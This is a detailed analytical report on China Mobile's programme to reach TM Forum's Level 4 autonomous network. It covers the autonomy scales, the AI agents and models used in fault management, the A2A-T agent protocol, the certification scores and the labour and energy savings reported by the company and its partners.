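# China Mobile's autonomous network programme and AI in network operations

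## The programme, the network and the scale of autonomy levels

China Mobile, the world's largest mobile operator by subscribers, set out to have software handle most of the daily running of its network by 2025. The industry calls a network that largely runs itself an autonomous network. China Mobile stated its goal as Level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 published by TM Forum, a telecom industry association. At Level 4, software working within a defined scope detects faults, works out their causes, and chooses and applies remedies, while people still set the goals. The programme dates from 2019, and China Mobile helped to write the TM Forum scale.

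### What running a network involves

China Mobile treats radio, core, IP, optical and cloud as five technical domains with one management layer on top, as Lingli Deng, a researcher at the company, explained in TM Forum's *China Mobile aims for widespread network autonomy by 2025*. For example, the signal from a video call on a phone first reaches a base station, which belongs to the radio network. Optical fibre and IP routers, which forward data between networks, carry it to the core, where software checks the subscriber's identity and sets up the connection. Much of that software runs on the operator's own cloud servers.

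Operations and maintenance is the daily work of monitoring, repairing, configuring and tuning the network. Equipment raises an alarm when something leaves its normal range. Staff in a network operations centre watch the alarms, open a fault ticket for a problem and close it once service is back. They can make many repairs remotely, such as restarting a unit, switching to a spare or returning to an earlier software version, but a dead circuit board needs a technician on site.

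Much of the work doesn't start with a fault. Engineers change configurations when they connect a business customer or upgrade software, and a botched change causes a fault. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) calculates the number of major faults an operator causes by multiplying the number of major changes by the share that fail at the first attempt. Engineers also tune the radio network, because people move around during the day and an antenna setting that suits an office district at noon may work badly there at night.

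The following fault will serve as an example from here on. The link that connects a base station to the rest of the network fails in the middle of the night. The management system loses contact with the base station and raises an alarm. The router at the other end of the link and the optical equipment also raise alarms, and neighbouring base stations soon report overload as the phones that lost service connect to them. A person or a system has to recognise that these alarms have a single cause, locate it, choose a remedy and check that it worked.

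In June 2024, according to TM Forum, China Mobile's 31 provincial companies served 1 billion mobile customers and 309 million fixed broadband customers. The best baseline for the cost of serving them dates from 2021, when Tanner, in *China Mobile customizes AN Methodology to slash 5G OpEx*, a case study for TM Forum, put the operations staff at about 59,000 and annual spending on operations and maintenance at about CNY 140 billion. That is roughly CNY 2.4 million per employee, far more than a salary, so most of the money must go elsewhere. Some probably goes to electricity and outsourced labour, since TM Forum counts both among the costs that autonomy should cut. Savings on the company's own labour can therefore reduce only part of this spending.

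China Mobile's network was already producing more alarms than people could read. Li Huidi, a vice president of the company, told Tanner that software was processing an average of 100 million device alarms a day and could reduce a thousand alarms to one fault ticket. Even if it did so for every alarm, about 100,000 tickets a day would remain. The network also grew from 500,000 5G base stations in the 2021 case study to 1.28 million by the time of Deng's interview about two years later. The provincial companies bought from different vendors and differed in skill. When China Mobile first evaluated all 31 of them for autonomy, it found 1,100 shortcomings.

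### The six levels

TM Forum splits any operations task into five activities. Four form a sequence: sensing what is going on, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. The fifth, intent, states the desired result without specifying how to achieve it. An autonomy level describes how these activities are divided between people and systems.

| Level | Senses | Analyses | Decides | Acts | Sets the goal | Scope |
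|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | People | People | People | People | People | Not applicable |
| 1, assisted | Both | People | People | Both | People | Selected scenarios |
| 2, partial | Both | Both | People | Software | People | Selected scenarios |
| 3, conditional | Software | Both | Both | Software | People | Selected scenarios |
| 4, high | Software | Software | Software | Software | Both | Selected scenarios |
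| 5, full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software | All scenarios |

This is the 2024 version of the scale. In the original 2019 version, people did all the sensing at Level 1 and all the analysis at Level 2. The row for Level 4 is the same in both versions.

ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Levels of autonomous network* (2024) covers faults in much more detail. It is the European edition of a specification by 3GPP, the body that standardises mobile networks. It divides fault management into eleven groups of tasks and assigns each group to people or software at each autonomy level. For the failed link, the assignments are as follows.

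At Level 0, an engineer does the work manually. A screen may display the alarms, but the engineer reads them, works out how they are related, traces the fault to the link and types the commands that move traffic to a backup.

At Level 1, software gathers some of the data and discards redundant alarms, using filters that engineers have specified. It can also switch to the backup link once an engineer has specified that step. Engineers still have to recognise the fault and choose the remedy.

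Level 2 adds recognition. The software uses criteria that engineers supplied to detect a fault and identify the equipment responsible, in this example the link rather than the base station's radio. An engineer must still work out why the link failed and what to do about it.

At Level 3 the software also looks for the root cause, and it can repair certain faults. For example, engineers might write a rule to move traffic to the backup link if the port is down at both ends and the backup is healthy. The software checks these conditions and moves the traffic without human intervention. This is a closed loop, a cycle of sensing, analysing, deciding and acting that software completes by itself. It still relies on rules that people wrote, so an engineer has to handle any fault that fits no rule.

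At Level 4 the engineers instead set a goal, such as a maximum recovery time for the district. The software turns the goal into its own settings for filtering, diagnosis and recovery. It may predict the link failure from the performance data and move the traffic beforehand. Afterwards it checks whether it met the goal.

Level 5 removes the preset human instructions and the limits on scope. The software would handle this fault and any other, and people could supervise if they chose to.

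All this assumes that there is a backup link. If a digger has cut the only fibre, no command will restore service, and 3GPP excludes physical repairs from the scoring. A network could therefore reach a high level in fault management while technicians still drive out to make repairs every night. TM Forum's blueprint is a little stricter. It describes Level 4 as full automation of the network operations centre's work in the chosen scenarios, plus site work that a technician finishes in one visit.

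### Level 4 and its neighbours

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most for China Mobile's claims. The two levels are easy to confuse because at both, the traffic may move to the backup link without human intervention. The practical difference is who wrote the rule that moved it. An engineer writes the rules at Level 3, while in TM Forum's account, AI generates them at Level 4 and people assist the systems in operations rather than the other way round.

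3GPP is more cautious. In ETSI's text, the software at Level 4 still translates goals with the help of information that people have defined. People therefore still give instructions, but on how to interpret a goal rather than how to diagnose a broken link. At every level, including Level 4, a decision that a person has reviewed also overrides the software's decision. TM Forum's own design for fault management at Level 4 is also less absolute than its slogan. It specifies automatic handling of at least 90% of the sub-scenarios and keeps human review for some repairs and for high-risk commands.

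Level 5 differs from Level 4 mainly in scope. Each assessment covers one scenario, which combines one operations task with one network domain, such as fault management in the radio network. TM Forum uses the term "high-value scenarios" for those expected to have the greatest effect on cost or service. Level 4 in one of them is weak evidence of Level 4 in another. If a router in the IP network had caused the dead link, a Level 4 score for radio faults would not guarantee that software could deal with the fault.

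A valid Level 4 claim can be narrow. *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (Telecoms Tech News, 2026) reports that NBN Co, an Australian broadband company, obtained a Level 4 validation in June 2026 for managing one problem on its fixed wireless network, a weather condition that bends radio signals. TM Forum modelled its scale on the one for self-driving cars, and the article notes that a Level 4 car still has a driver's seat.

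The loops' goals can also conflict. At night, an energy-saving loop may be about to shut down the cell that the fault loop needs to cover for the lost base station. TM Forum concedes that a Level 4 system may not be able to settle such conflicts. A Level 5 system would set the priorities itself, but Deng doubts that operators will take that step in their live networks.

Scores come from questionnaires. For radio fault management, one of TM Forum's questions covers alarm filtering and carries 5% of the weight. The highest answer is that the system filters out redundant alarms automatically, the next is that it filters them using rules people defined, and the lowest is that people do the filtering. Weighting the answers produces decimal scores, and averaging these across scenarios and provinces produces an overall figure, such as the 2.85 that Deng gave for the whole network. This average can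 rise while some tasks remain almost entirely manual.

### Where the 2025 target came from

*Autonomous Networks*, a paper for TM Forum published on 15 May 2019, set out the first version of the six-level scale (Boasman-Patel, Sun and colleagues, 2019). Its co-editors, from Huawei, China Mobile and Orange, wanted operators to offer "zero wait, zero touch, zero trouble" services, meaning that a customer gets a connection at once, has nothing to configure and never notices a fault. China Mobile dates its own programme to the same year in a press release that Mobile World Live carried in March 2025.

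Some of the groundwork dates back to July 2018, when Nokia (2018) announced a joint laboratory with China Mobile in Hangzhou to research the use of machine learning for predicting traffic and managing radio resources. By January 2021 the two companies had tried such software on the live 5G network. Nokia (2021) reported that it forecast bandwidth and detected anomalies with 90% accuracy. Nokia has also worked with China Mobile's provincial companies in Guangdong, Beijing and Fujian since 2022, according to TM Forum's *China Mobile's new GenAI solution leads to $7 million in opex savings*.

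Huawei had a broader role. Besides co-editing the scale, it worked with China Mobile on the plan for reaching Level 4, including the method for evaluating the provincial companies once or twice a year. ZTE, the other large Chinese equipment maker, supplied a system of cooperating AI agents that China Mobile used at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. GSMA's *End to End Automation of Networks Operations* (2025) covers the event, and ZTE's *中兴通讯自智网络白皮书* (2026) lists a joint innovation laboratory with China Mobile. All three companies sell network equipment and the software to automate it, so their success figures are sales material as well as evidence.

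The target was public by 2021. In Tanner's case study, the chairman, Yang Jie, says that China Mobile aimed to reach Level 4 by 2025. Li Huidi gave the stages as full Level 2 and partial Level 3 in 2021 and 2022, then "full L4 by 2025". Li also counted Level 4 cases in at least half a dozen areas already in 2021, four years before the target date, but a case is much smaller than a network.

China Mobile's provincial companies set their own targets based on the group's. Advanced Television's *Autonomous Networks* (2022) reports that China Mobile Beijing, which had over 20 million mobile users, planned to reach Level 3 by 2022, Level 3.5 by 2023 and Level 4 by 2025, and that it scored itself by a standard its parent company had developed. Huawei (2023) counted 14 operators, including China Mobile, that were working to reach Level 4 between 2025 and 2027.

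Deng told TM Forum that the target covered "almost all the services" China Mobile offered or expected to add, and called it the largest undertaking of its kind. That goes well beyond what Level 4 requires, since the level by definition applies to selected scenarios. By November 2024 TM Forum was describing a narrower "new Level 4 goal" for China Mobile that concentrated on high-value scenarios. The company had mapped more than 100 end-to-end operations scenarios, ranked them by value and planned to start with pilots in the most valuable, with the rest to follow eventually. In 2026 Li spoke of upgrading 21 high-value scenarios, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Mobile's EVP Li Huidi*. If China Mobile reaches Level 4 in those 21, it will have met the later goal but may still be some way from what Deng described.

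## How AI models and agents do the work

China Mobile builds its high-value scenarios on a common design, which became part of Chinese industry standards in 2026. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology approved four standards on autonomous networks, according to an announcement carried by the news site China.com in August. China Mobile led the drafting of all four, and Huawei and ZTE took part in each. The architecture standard, YD/T 6764-2026, took effect on 1 June, and the other three, on intent, knowledge and abnormal events, took effect on 1 September. Some of China Mobile's provincial companies were already running such systems by then, so the standards describe existing practice at least as much as they guide it.

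### Layers, loops and steps

The architecture standard divides network management into four layers. The network element layer consists of individual devices, such as routers and base stations. The resource layer manages the devices of one technical domain, the service layer combines several domains into a service, and the business layer handles customers and their orders.

Three closed loops run through these layers. According to *Challenges and practices of AIOPS for carrier IP network* (Yang, 2026), a presentation from China Mobile, the resource loop stays within one domain, the service loop crosses domains, and the business loop starts from a customer's requirements. The resource loop is enough if the IP network can move traffic off the failed link by itself. The service loop is needed when software has to connect the failed link with alarms from the radio network.

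The standard on abnormal events, YD/T 7013-2026, sorts them by severity into risks, degradations and interruptions. A slowly weakening optical signal would be a risk, and a dead link is an interruption. Handling an event takes five steps: identify it, locate the cause, draw up a plan, carry it out and report back. An engineer could follow the same steps by hand, so the steps alone do not show how autonomous a network is.

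### Copilots and agents

China Mobile and Huawei developed role-based AI copilots and scenario-based AI agents for this work, according to TM Forum's *China Mobile achieves Level 4 AN in network operation center with intelligent agents*. A copilot answers questions and gives advice to people in a particular job, such as field technicians, but they decide and act. An agent carries out a particular task, such as handling faults in the IP network. It plans the steps, calls the tools it needs and can change the network itself.

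Agents and copilots can share a task. TM Forum's *AN agent for 5G bearer networks* describes a pilot by China Mobile's Guangdong company in which an agent monitors and diagnoses common faults, and a copilot helps the engineer with faults that still need manual diagnosis. ZTE divides its products in the same way, into "expert" types that complete a process without staff and "copilot" types that help staff work faster.

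They differ in who acts, which can't always be judged by how much work the software does. Yang describes a planning tool for China Mobile's backbone network that monitors the links, predicts their performance, calculates a better path and checks it. The path takes effect only after a person confirms it, so the tool is a copilot in the sense used here, even though the person may do little more than press a button.

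In *Leveraging AI Agents for Autonomous Networks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that copilots cannot take a network past Level 3 because their ability to intervene unprompted is too limited. They propose a reference architecture for agents that can intervene on their own initiative. The authors work at the software company AsiaInfo, Tsinghua University and the French laboratory Verimag, not at China Mobile, so their architecture is not evidence of how China Mobile's agents work.

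*Large Model based Agents for Network Operation and Maintenance* (Guo, 2025) is an Internet-Draft, a working document with no official standing that China Mobile submitted to the internet's standards community. It describes an agent with a large model at its centre and four functions around it. Perception takes in alarms and requests. Memory holds the details of the current task as well as past faults and their solutions. Planning breaks the task into smaller ones and selects a tool for each. Action turns the result into commands that the network can execute. The tools are mostly existing systems, such as the software that manages the routers. Guo writes that staff connected most of these systems by hand before agents were introduced.

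### Why one model is not enough

A large language model can interpret a fault ticket or a maintenance manual and generalise to new situations. For sorting through 100 million alarms a day, a much smaller model trained only for that job is a better choice because it is faster and costs less. China Mobile therefore uses large and small models together, and Guo's agents can call a small model during a task, for example to diagnose a traffic problem.

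Some network adjustments must happen too quickly for a large model to make them. Wu and colleagues built an agent that adjusts a radio link within 10 milliseconds. Small neural networks and fixed rules make the adjustments, while a separate, slower language model translates people's instructions into new priorities for the small networks.

Neither kind of model is a reliable source for which router serves which base station, so a knowledge graph supplies these facts. In Guo's version, devices are the nodes and the connections between them are the edges. The software picks out the device names in an alarm or a request, looks them up in the graph and passes the connected devices and events to the large model. The model can then reason about the actual network rather than a typical one. This requires an up-to-date graph, so YD/T 7019-2026, the standard on knowledge, covers the whole process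 from extracting information to merging, storing and recommending it.

Yang's presentation shows how China Mobile combines these parts to deal with faults in its IP network. One model handles measurements over time, such as traffic, and another handles text, such as alarms and tickets. A graph records how the devices connect. A fault model draws on all three to detect anomalies, predict faults and locate root causes. Yang's reason for training dedicated models is that general-purpose ones don't understand the field.

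TM Forum's *How multi-agent AI is transforming network fault repair* describes a system at China Mobile's Zhejiang company that handles faults in stages. A small model groups the alarms, and a graph links them by time and place. A large model then diagnoses the fault step by step. Its developers adapted it with more than 100,000 items of fault data and 237 detailed fault scenarios, and experts can add reasoning steps in ordinary language when a rare fault occurs. Finally, the system tests the repair on a digital twin, a software replica of the network.

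Accounts of China Mobile's work identify two large models by name or size. The company built one of them with Huawei, with more than 10 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training. That is fairly small by Guo's definition, which says large models have billions to trillions of parameters. The model supports the copilots and agents that handle faults and customer complaints in Guangdong and Zhejiang. Teams had to adapt the models with local data because the provincial companies differ in their business and data.

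The other is the Jiutian network model, which China Mobile developed in-house. Li Huidi, the executive who set out the stages of the Level 4 target, presented it in March 2026 as the basis of a system for faults that cross domains, according to Developing Telecoms. Li did not specify which steps the model performs. Yang gave more detail on the IP network in a presentation the same month but did not name Jiutian, so it is unclear whether the Guangdong example below uses it.

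### A backhaul fault in Guangdong

The failed link from the earlier example belongs to the IP backhaul, the part of the network that carries traffic between base stations and the core. In 2023 China Mobile processed 30,000 backhaul fault tickets a month in Guangdong, and back-office experts spent an average of 45 minutes on each. That comes to 22,500 hours a month, or the full-time work of roughly 135 people. The experts also had to coordinate with on-site staff, and a ticket typically took 30 to 100 minutes to resolve.

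China Mobile Guangdong's *GB1059D IP Network Fault Management Questionnaire Evidence* (2025) shows how software now handles such a ticket. The company compiled it in October 2025 to support its answers to a TM Forum questionnaire, and gave itself the top answer on every question. The document is therefore a reliable guide to what the system is designed to do, but weaker evidence of how often it succeeds.

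Before a fault occurs, engineers describe in ordinary language how they want the system to handle faults, for example by restoring service before looking into the repair. A large model turns this description into a diagnostic procedure for each type of fault, a sequence of checks that software can run. At Level 3, an engineer would have written these procedures.

When the link fails, the system reads the alarms, the logs, the equipment's self-test results and minute-by-minute figures on traffic, packet loss and delay. It groups the alarms, marks one as the root and treats the rest as its consequences. Then it takes over the fault ticket, recognises the type of fault, loads the matching procedure and lists the affected services. Up to this point, the software has changed only the ticket. In Guangzhou, the provincial capital, the system measures the quality of the traffic itself to decide which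 faults are most urgent, according to Total Telecom's *AN Agent*.

Next it locates the cause through queries that don't change the network, narrowing the fault down first to a device and then to a part or a port. For a failed port, the system checks the status of the device and port at the near end of the link, then at the far end. If a device is offline, the system sends it a ping (a short message that a working device returns), tests the management connection and queries the neighbouring devices. In one of Guangdong's examples, the port had failed because a device had lost power. For a connection with many transmission errors, the system reads the optical power millisecond by millisecond. In another example, these readings pointed to a faulty fibre.

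The plan may have two parts. To restore service, the software calculates another path for the traffic. To repair the fault, it writes instructions for a technician, such as to push a connector back in firmly and to replace it if the alarm persists. The top answer in the questionnaire also requires the system to compare possible solutions by simulation, but Guangdong's examples show only the calculated path and the instructions.

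The system then executes the first part itself by switching the traffic to the new path. This is the only network change the document shows the software making. A technician does the repair with help from a copilot, an AI assistant in a mobile app that can look up the diagnosis, the current alarms and the optical power.

For the report, the system records the paths before and after the switch and keeps the diagnosis with the ticket for later review. One screen looks like a chat, but Guangdong added a note that it shows historical records, not a conversation with a person. The note matters for the score because a conversation would suggest that an engineer had guided the diagnosis.

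The agent mainly replaces the expert in the back office. Guangdong demonstrates automatic rerouting only for interrupted connections, which account for 1.14% of the tickets on this network. Port failures account for about 60% and offline devices for another 21%. Guangdong's examples for the other ticket types all end in manual work, such as restoring power, refastening a circuit board or replacing an optical module. A port failure can also interrupt a connection, so the software may reroute traffic for more than 1.14% of tickets.

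Software can do more to repair configuration faults than hardware faults, because no equipment needs replacing. According to ZTE, a repair agent in the Zhejiang transport network turns the suggested remedy into new settings and tests them on the digital twin. The simulation shows whether the settings would clear the fault and whether they would cause problems elsewhere, and the agent then decides whether to apply them. If a device is broken, the system only guides the technician.

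### Faults that cross domains

The backhaul agent covers only one part of the network. If the failed link takes down the base station, the radio network also raises alarms, and under the traditional process its staff receive a separate ticket. Guo describes how one fault produces tickets in several domains, each of which investigates separately and reports back to a central monitoring team. Radio engineers can spend time looking for a fault that is in another domain's equipment.

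Guo's solution is a monitoring agent above the domain agents, with access to the alarms and connections of every domain. It starts the investigation, queries the radio, IP and other domain agents, and combines their answers into one conclusion. The domain agents keep their specialised procedures and tools.

TM Forum describes a fault that software can fix from start to finish. The system receives two alarms, one for a mobile cell that is out of service and one for a transport network circuit board that has lost power. One agent traces the cell failure to the board, and another sends the command to switch the board back on, which clears both alarms. A radio agent working alone could have restarted the cell repeatedly without effect.

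The system that Li presented in March 2026 handles such faults in three phases: service assurance, fault repair and network restoration. Li did not define them in detail, but the names suggest an order of priority. For the dead base station, the system would first keep customers connected, perhaps through neighbouring cells, then have the link repaired, and finally return the traffic and settings to normal. The last phase matters because traffic rerouted at night could overload another link the next morning if nobody restored the original route. China Mobile has piloted the system at provincial level and plans to extend it nationwide.

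China Mobile and ZTE are also developing a "Digital Employee" that supervises other agents. They started from the view that existing agents work in isolation, follow fixed sequences and focus on technical measurements in their own area, and that no agent is accountable for the whole service. People assign the Digital Employee an area of work, performance targets and the service levels it must meet. In a trial in Shandong province, it managed six agents.

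The Digital Employee uses two graphs to find the cause of a problem. One shows how the equipment physically connects, and the other shows how a problem in one place can set off alarms elsewhere. The second graph is necessary because problems do not always spread along physical connections. The overloaded neighbours of the dead base station, for example, have no connection to the failed link. A graph neural network, a model designed to learn from graphs, helps to search them, and a large language model helps to infer the most likely root cause. The Digital Employee then ranks the repair orders, chooses a temporary remedy based on the effect on services, and follows the repair until it is complete. It also writes a daily summary that lists overdue orders and states whether it met its service levels.

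GSMA's *Mobile Innovation Report 2026* (2026) uses "digital employee" for this central coordinator, but in its white paper ZTE uses the term for a whole range of agents, including copilots that coordinate nothing. A count of digital employees is therefore a poor guide to how many agents can supervise others.

### How agents find and talk to one another

A supervising agent needs to know which other agents exist and what they can do. This is difficult in a network with equipment from many vendors, because each vendor may supply its own agents. Guo noted in October 2025 that agents needed a common message format and ways to discover and authenticate one another, and that no complete solution existed for networks.

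Part of the answer was Agent2Agent (A2A), a general protocol from Google. IETF's *Applicability of A2A to the Network Management* (2026) explains that each agent publishes an "Agent Card", a standard-format file listing its capabilities, and that agents exchange messages and results in a structured way. But A2A has no telecom vocabulary, so two agents can exchange a message about a "fault" and still interpret the task differently.

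China Mobile and its partners therefore developed A2A-T, an extension of the protocol for telecom networks, and OpenAN, open-source software that implements it. Linux Foundation Networking (2026), which hosts the project, announced it on 25 June 2026. China Mobile and Huawei contributed the initial code, and China Mobile chairs the project. The software has three main parts: a registry of agents, a centre for designing and running multi-agent workflows, and a toolkit for sending and receiving A2A-T messages.

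The registry works like a directory in which agents list what they can do. Another agent can then search for a partner by capability, without engineers having to connect the two in advance. According to *中国移动联合产业伙伴发布通信智能体协同开源项目OpenAN* (2026), a report on the website of the state news agency Xinhua, Google had not released the code of its own registry, so the OpenAN developers wrote a new one. It supports more than 1,000 agents and runs entirely on the operator's own servers, so messages about the state of the network do not have to pass through an outside cloud service.

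Besides a security extension, A2A-T adds a field that names the high-value scenario at the start of an exchange. If the monitoring agent contacts the IP agent about the dead base station, the field identifies the task as fault management before either agent interprets any free text. TM Forum's *Agents that understand telecom. Trusted autonomy for production* (2026) describes more message types for structured tasks and for subscribing to events in another domain. With these, the radio agent could learn of a failed link as soon as the IP agent reports it.

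A2A-T also lets agents negotiate. Suppose the monitoring agent asks for a diagnosis but leaves out the port number. Without negotiation, the request may fail and the agents may have to restart the whole session, including the parts that had already succeeded. With A2A-T, the IP agent can ask for the missing number and carry on. The agents can also agree beforehand on whether a goal, such as restoring service within ten minutes, is feasible. According to Xinhua, the benefits include shorter delays and fewer wasted tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. Processing tokens takes computing time, and a fault that involves six agents can require many messages.

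In June 2026, a TM Forum project that included China Mobile demonstrated agents from seven vendors working together in this way, including on a fault that spanned the radio and transport networks, according to TM Forum's *Agent fabric*. That month, Linux Foundation Networking still classed OpenAN as a candidate project and scheduled its commercial verification for 2027. China Mobile has promised to deploy the software at scale on live networks, but the Guangdong system was handling tickets before OpenAN existed.

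## Whether Level 4 was reached and what it has saved

By the end of 2025, China Mobile had reached Level 4 for some operations tasks in some provinces. Its original target was Level 4 across its whole network, but it has apparently never published a score showing that it achieved this. The savings it reports are plausible in size, but nearly all lack a stated baseline.

The claim that China Mobile has reached Level 4 is best known from TM Forum's case study *China Mobile achieves Level 4 AN in network operation center*, which credits the company with a "dark NOC", a network operations centre meant to run with almost no staff intervention. Certain scenarios did score 4, but it is less clear that the score measures autonomy, and the scenarios cover too little of the network to show that all of it is at Level 4.

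### The scores from 2023 to 2026

China Mobile's whole production network averaged Level 2.85 in 2023, according to Lingli Deng's interview with TM Forum. For the same year, the company reported an average of 3.2 for high-value scenarios in network operations. That figure excludes tasks that China Mobile considered less important and had presumably automated less. Deng attributed the low overall average to the 31 provincial companies, which ran their networks independently.

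For the whole network to move from 2.85 to 4, nearly every task in nearly every province would have to reach Level 4. Level 5 barely exists in practice, so no task can score far enough above 4 to make up for one that scores 2.

The 2023 figures also predate TM Forum's standardisation of its scoring method in 2024. *Autonomous networks: in search of best practice*, a benchmark report for the association (Webb and Bushaus, 2024), found that about four in five respondents to its survey of operators considered it at least somewhat challenging to evaluate their level. Scores of 2.85 or 3.2 can therefore be compared only roughly with later ones.

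In June 2025 China Mobile was "nearing" Level 4 in several domains, including radio faults and IP backhaul, according to *TM Forum launches first industry validation for autonomous network progress*, a TM Forum press release published by Fierce Network. Martin's *China Mobile*, a case study for the research firm STL Partners, counted 13 high-value scenarios that the operator had publicised as Level 4 by the same month. TM Forum had published questionnaires for only seven scenarios by then, so China Mobile probably judged some of the 13 by its own standard.

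China Mobile still regarded the move from Level 3 to Level 4 as unfinished on 11 October 2025, less than three months before the deadline, when it released an upgraded "AI+" plan that listed the move among its goals. *中国移动发布“AI+”行动计划升级暨“AI+”生态联盟* (田, 2025) gives several targets for the end of 2028, such as doubling total investment in AI, but it mentions the Level 4 goal in a later sentence without a date, so 2028 isn't necessarily the new deadline.

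The strongest evidence came in November 2025, when TM Forum awarded 35 certificates to 21 operator networks. TelecomTV's *TM Forum accelerates industry momentum towards autonomous networks* (2025) lists China Mobile's provincial companies in Anhui, Fujian, Guangdong and Henan among the recipients. TM Forum later put the number of certificates at 37. A certificate can be for Level 2, 3 or 4, so the total doesn't show how many Level 4 results there were. Some of the scores behind the certificates are reported by the consultancy Bain. Guangdong and Henan each scored 4.0 for managing faults in the IP network. China Mobile also scored 4.0 for energy efficiency in the radio network, but only 3.6 for the stability of the core network.

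In March 2026 China Mobile was still upgrading its 21 high-value scenarios, according to Li Huidi, so at least some had not reached Level 4. In August, China.com's announcement of the new industry standards still described large-scale Level 4 deployment as under way. *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (Poulos, 2026) reports a statement by TM Forum's leaders in November that Asian operators were leading, but the statement does not include a score. No whole-network average score for the end of 2025 seems to be public. The network indicators in China Mobile's sustainability report, *2025年可持續發展報告* (2026), cover base stations, speeds and traffic, but not autonomy.

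### How a scenario gets its score

An operator first scores itself with TM Forum's evaluation tool, the weighted questionnaire described earlier. By Bain's count, 45 operators have used it for at least one scenario since its launch in 2024. Since June 2025, operators can also have the result validated by a certified evaluator, who assesses the scenario and submits the evidence to TM Forum for audit. According to TM Forum's *DTW Ignite new AN level assessment service validates progress toward Level 4* (2025), 13 member companies had taken the evaluator training by then. IBM was one of them, so evaluators can come from companies that sell automation.

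An audit can't correct a vague question, even if it can check whether the evidence supports the answer. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports that in March 2026 TM Forum itself found its tool too subjective and too high-level, and that it is working on improvements.

Guangdong, for example, scored 4.0 for IP faults after giving itself the top answer to every question, even though most of its examples ended in manual repairs. Such answers show that the system has certain capabilities, but not how many faults it resolves from start to finish.

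Martin reports a more impressive result for IP networks, where a system China Mobile developed with Huawei fixed all software faults in a closed loop. But most of Guangdong's tickets are for hardware problems that often need a technician. The score is therefore a reasonable measure of how far software has taken over diagnosis, but a poor measure of how many faults it clears alone.

Tests on live networks could supply the missing figure. Weekly Voice's *TM Forum and CAICT partner to enable live validation* (2026) reports that TM Forum signed an agreement in March 2026 with CAICT, a Chinese government think-tank for telecoms. CAICT will test operators' networks in China against the autonomy levels and assess the effect on the business. CAICT is not fully independent of China Mobile, because the Chinese state controls both, but a live test is still better evidence than a questionnaire. China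 Mobile's certificates from November 2025 predate the agreement, and no live result for the company seems to be public.

### Whether the scenarios represent the network

Operators choose which scenarios to submit, and Bain found that the leaders start with the easier ones. Energy efficiency is among the most advanced areas, with an industry average of 3.9. Change management, which covers adjustments to equipment and settings, such as new connections and upgrades, averages only 1.9. Bain gives no score for China Mobile in that area, an important gap because botched changes cause faults.

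The coverage is also partial. Four of the 31 provincial companies received the November certificates. Zhejiang, where China Mobile piloted its radio and core systems, was not among them, although it may have received one of the 13 certificates TM Forum had awarded earlier. The 21 scenarios Li mentioned are about a fifth of the more than 100 the company has mapped.

Fault management has spread further than the certificates show. By May 2026 it covered regions with 660 million subscribers, according to ovr.news' *TM Forum Tracks Telco Network Autonomy* (2026), an AI-written summary of an RCR Wireless article. That would be about two-thirds of China Mobile's mobile customers. The figure includes every subscriber in a region where the system runs, regardless of how many of the region's faults it handles.

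China Mobile therefore achieved "Level 4 in selected scenarios" rather than "a Level 4 network". TM Forum's *Assessing CSPs progress towards Level 4 autonomous networks* uses similarly limited wording for the whole industry, saying that operators are declaring Level 4 "in specific network domains".

### Comparison with other operators

China Mobile is nevertheless ahead of most of the industry. It scored 4.0 for IP faults, while the operators in Bain's data, most of which scored themselves, averaged 2.7 for fault management. Bain puts most operators between Levels 1 and 2 across their full operations, below China Mobile's 2.85 in 2023.

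Surveys of whole companies give widely different results. In TM Forum's latest survey, which had 125 respondents from 80 companies, 21% put their company at Level 3 or above, up from 19% a year earlier. Accenture found 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1, and only 22% expected to reach Level 4 by 2030. Fierce Network reports both results. IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks* puts the share that already claims Level 4 at 6%, and RCR Wireless' *Rethinking the race to Level 4* (2025) puts it at 4%.

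TM Forum's estimates also vary. Its March 2026 report placed most operators between Levels 2 and 3, while the summary on ovr.news puts its industry estimate at 1.5 to 2.1. This may be partly because some respondents think of their best domain and others of the whole company. China Mobile's lead is therefore clearer in individual scenarios than in any overall ranking.

### The reported savings

The following figures come from China Mobile or its partners.

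| Result | Scope | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Over 3,200 person-years saved | Programme, June 2025 | Fierce Network |
| 5,500 person-years a year | Network and customer operations | TM Forum |
| 6,000 person-years a year | Programme, March 2026 | Developing Telecoms |
| Over 100 person-years a year | Pilot for cross-domain faults, 110 million users | Developing Telecoms |
| Over 30% less back-office labour | Network operations centres | Fierce Network |
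| 30% shorter repair time on average | Faults and customer complaints | Fierce Network |
| 25% shorter repair time | Pilot for cross-domain faults | Developing Telecoms |
| Over 4 billion kWh saved | Programme, June 2025 | Fierce Network |
| Over 8 billion kWh a year | Programme, March 2026 | Developing Telecoms |
| About $7 million a year | Nokia project in three provinces | TM Forum |

The saving of 5,500 person-years is the only figure given with a baseline. It equalled about 10% of the workforce in network and customer operations, which implies a total of about 55,000 people. Three-quarters of the saving, or roughly 4,100 person-years, was in network operations.

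### Labour

The later figure of 6,000 person-years is also about 10% of the 59,000 operations staff China Mobile had in 2021, so the cut of more than 30% must apply to a smaller group. Even if all 6,000 person-years came from back-office work, that group would have fewer than 20,000 people. It probably consists of the experts who monitor and diagnose faults and excludes the technicians who visit sites.

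The figure of 3,200 person-years is harder to reconcile with the others. TM Forum's case study gives China Mobile 578 million 5G customers, which the company passed during 2025, so the figure of 5,500 person-years dates from around that time. Excluding customer operations does not fully explain the difference, because the network share of the 5,500 is still about 4,100. The two figures may cover different periods or sets of scenarios.

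Handling backhaul tickets in Guangdong took the equivalent of about 135 full-time experts in 2023. Guangdong has about 9% of China's population, so if other provinces had similar workloads relative to population, eliminating this work nationwide would save about 1,500 person-years. The cross-domain pilot saved just over 100 person-years for 110 million users, or roughly 900 if the savings scaled evenly to all of China Mobile's mobile customers. These rough estimates make a total of 6,000 person-years plausible, but only if many other tasks contribute.

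Li attributed the 6,000 to a redesign of 31 core workflows, which streamlined 45% of the manual and sequential tasks and made key operations 70% more efficient. Some of the saving may therefore come from simpler procedures rather than AI. Much manual work could also remain. Activating an IP backhaul connection used to take 54 steps, 41 of them manual, and if the redesign removed 45% of those 41, more than 20 would be left.

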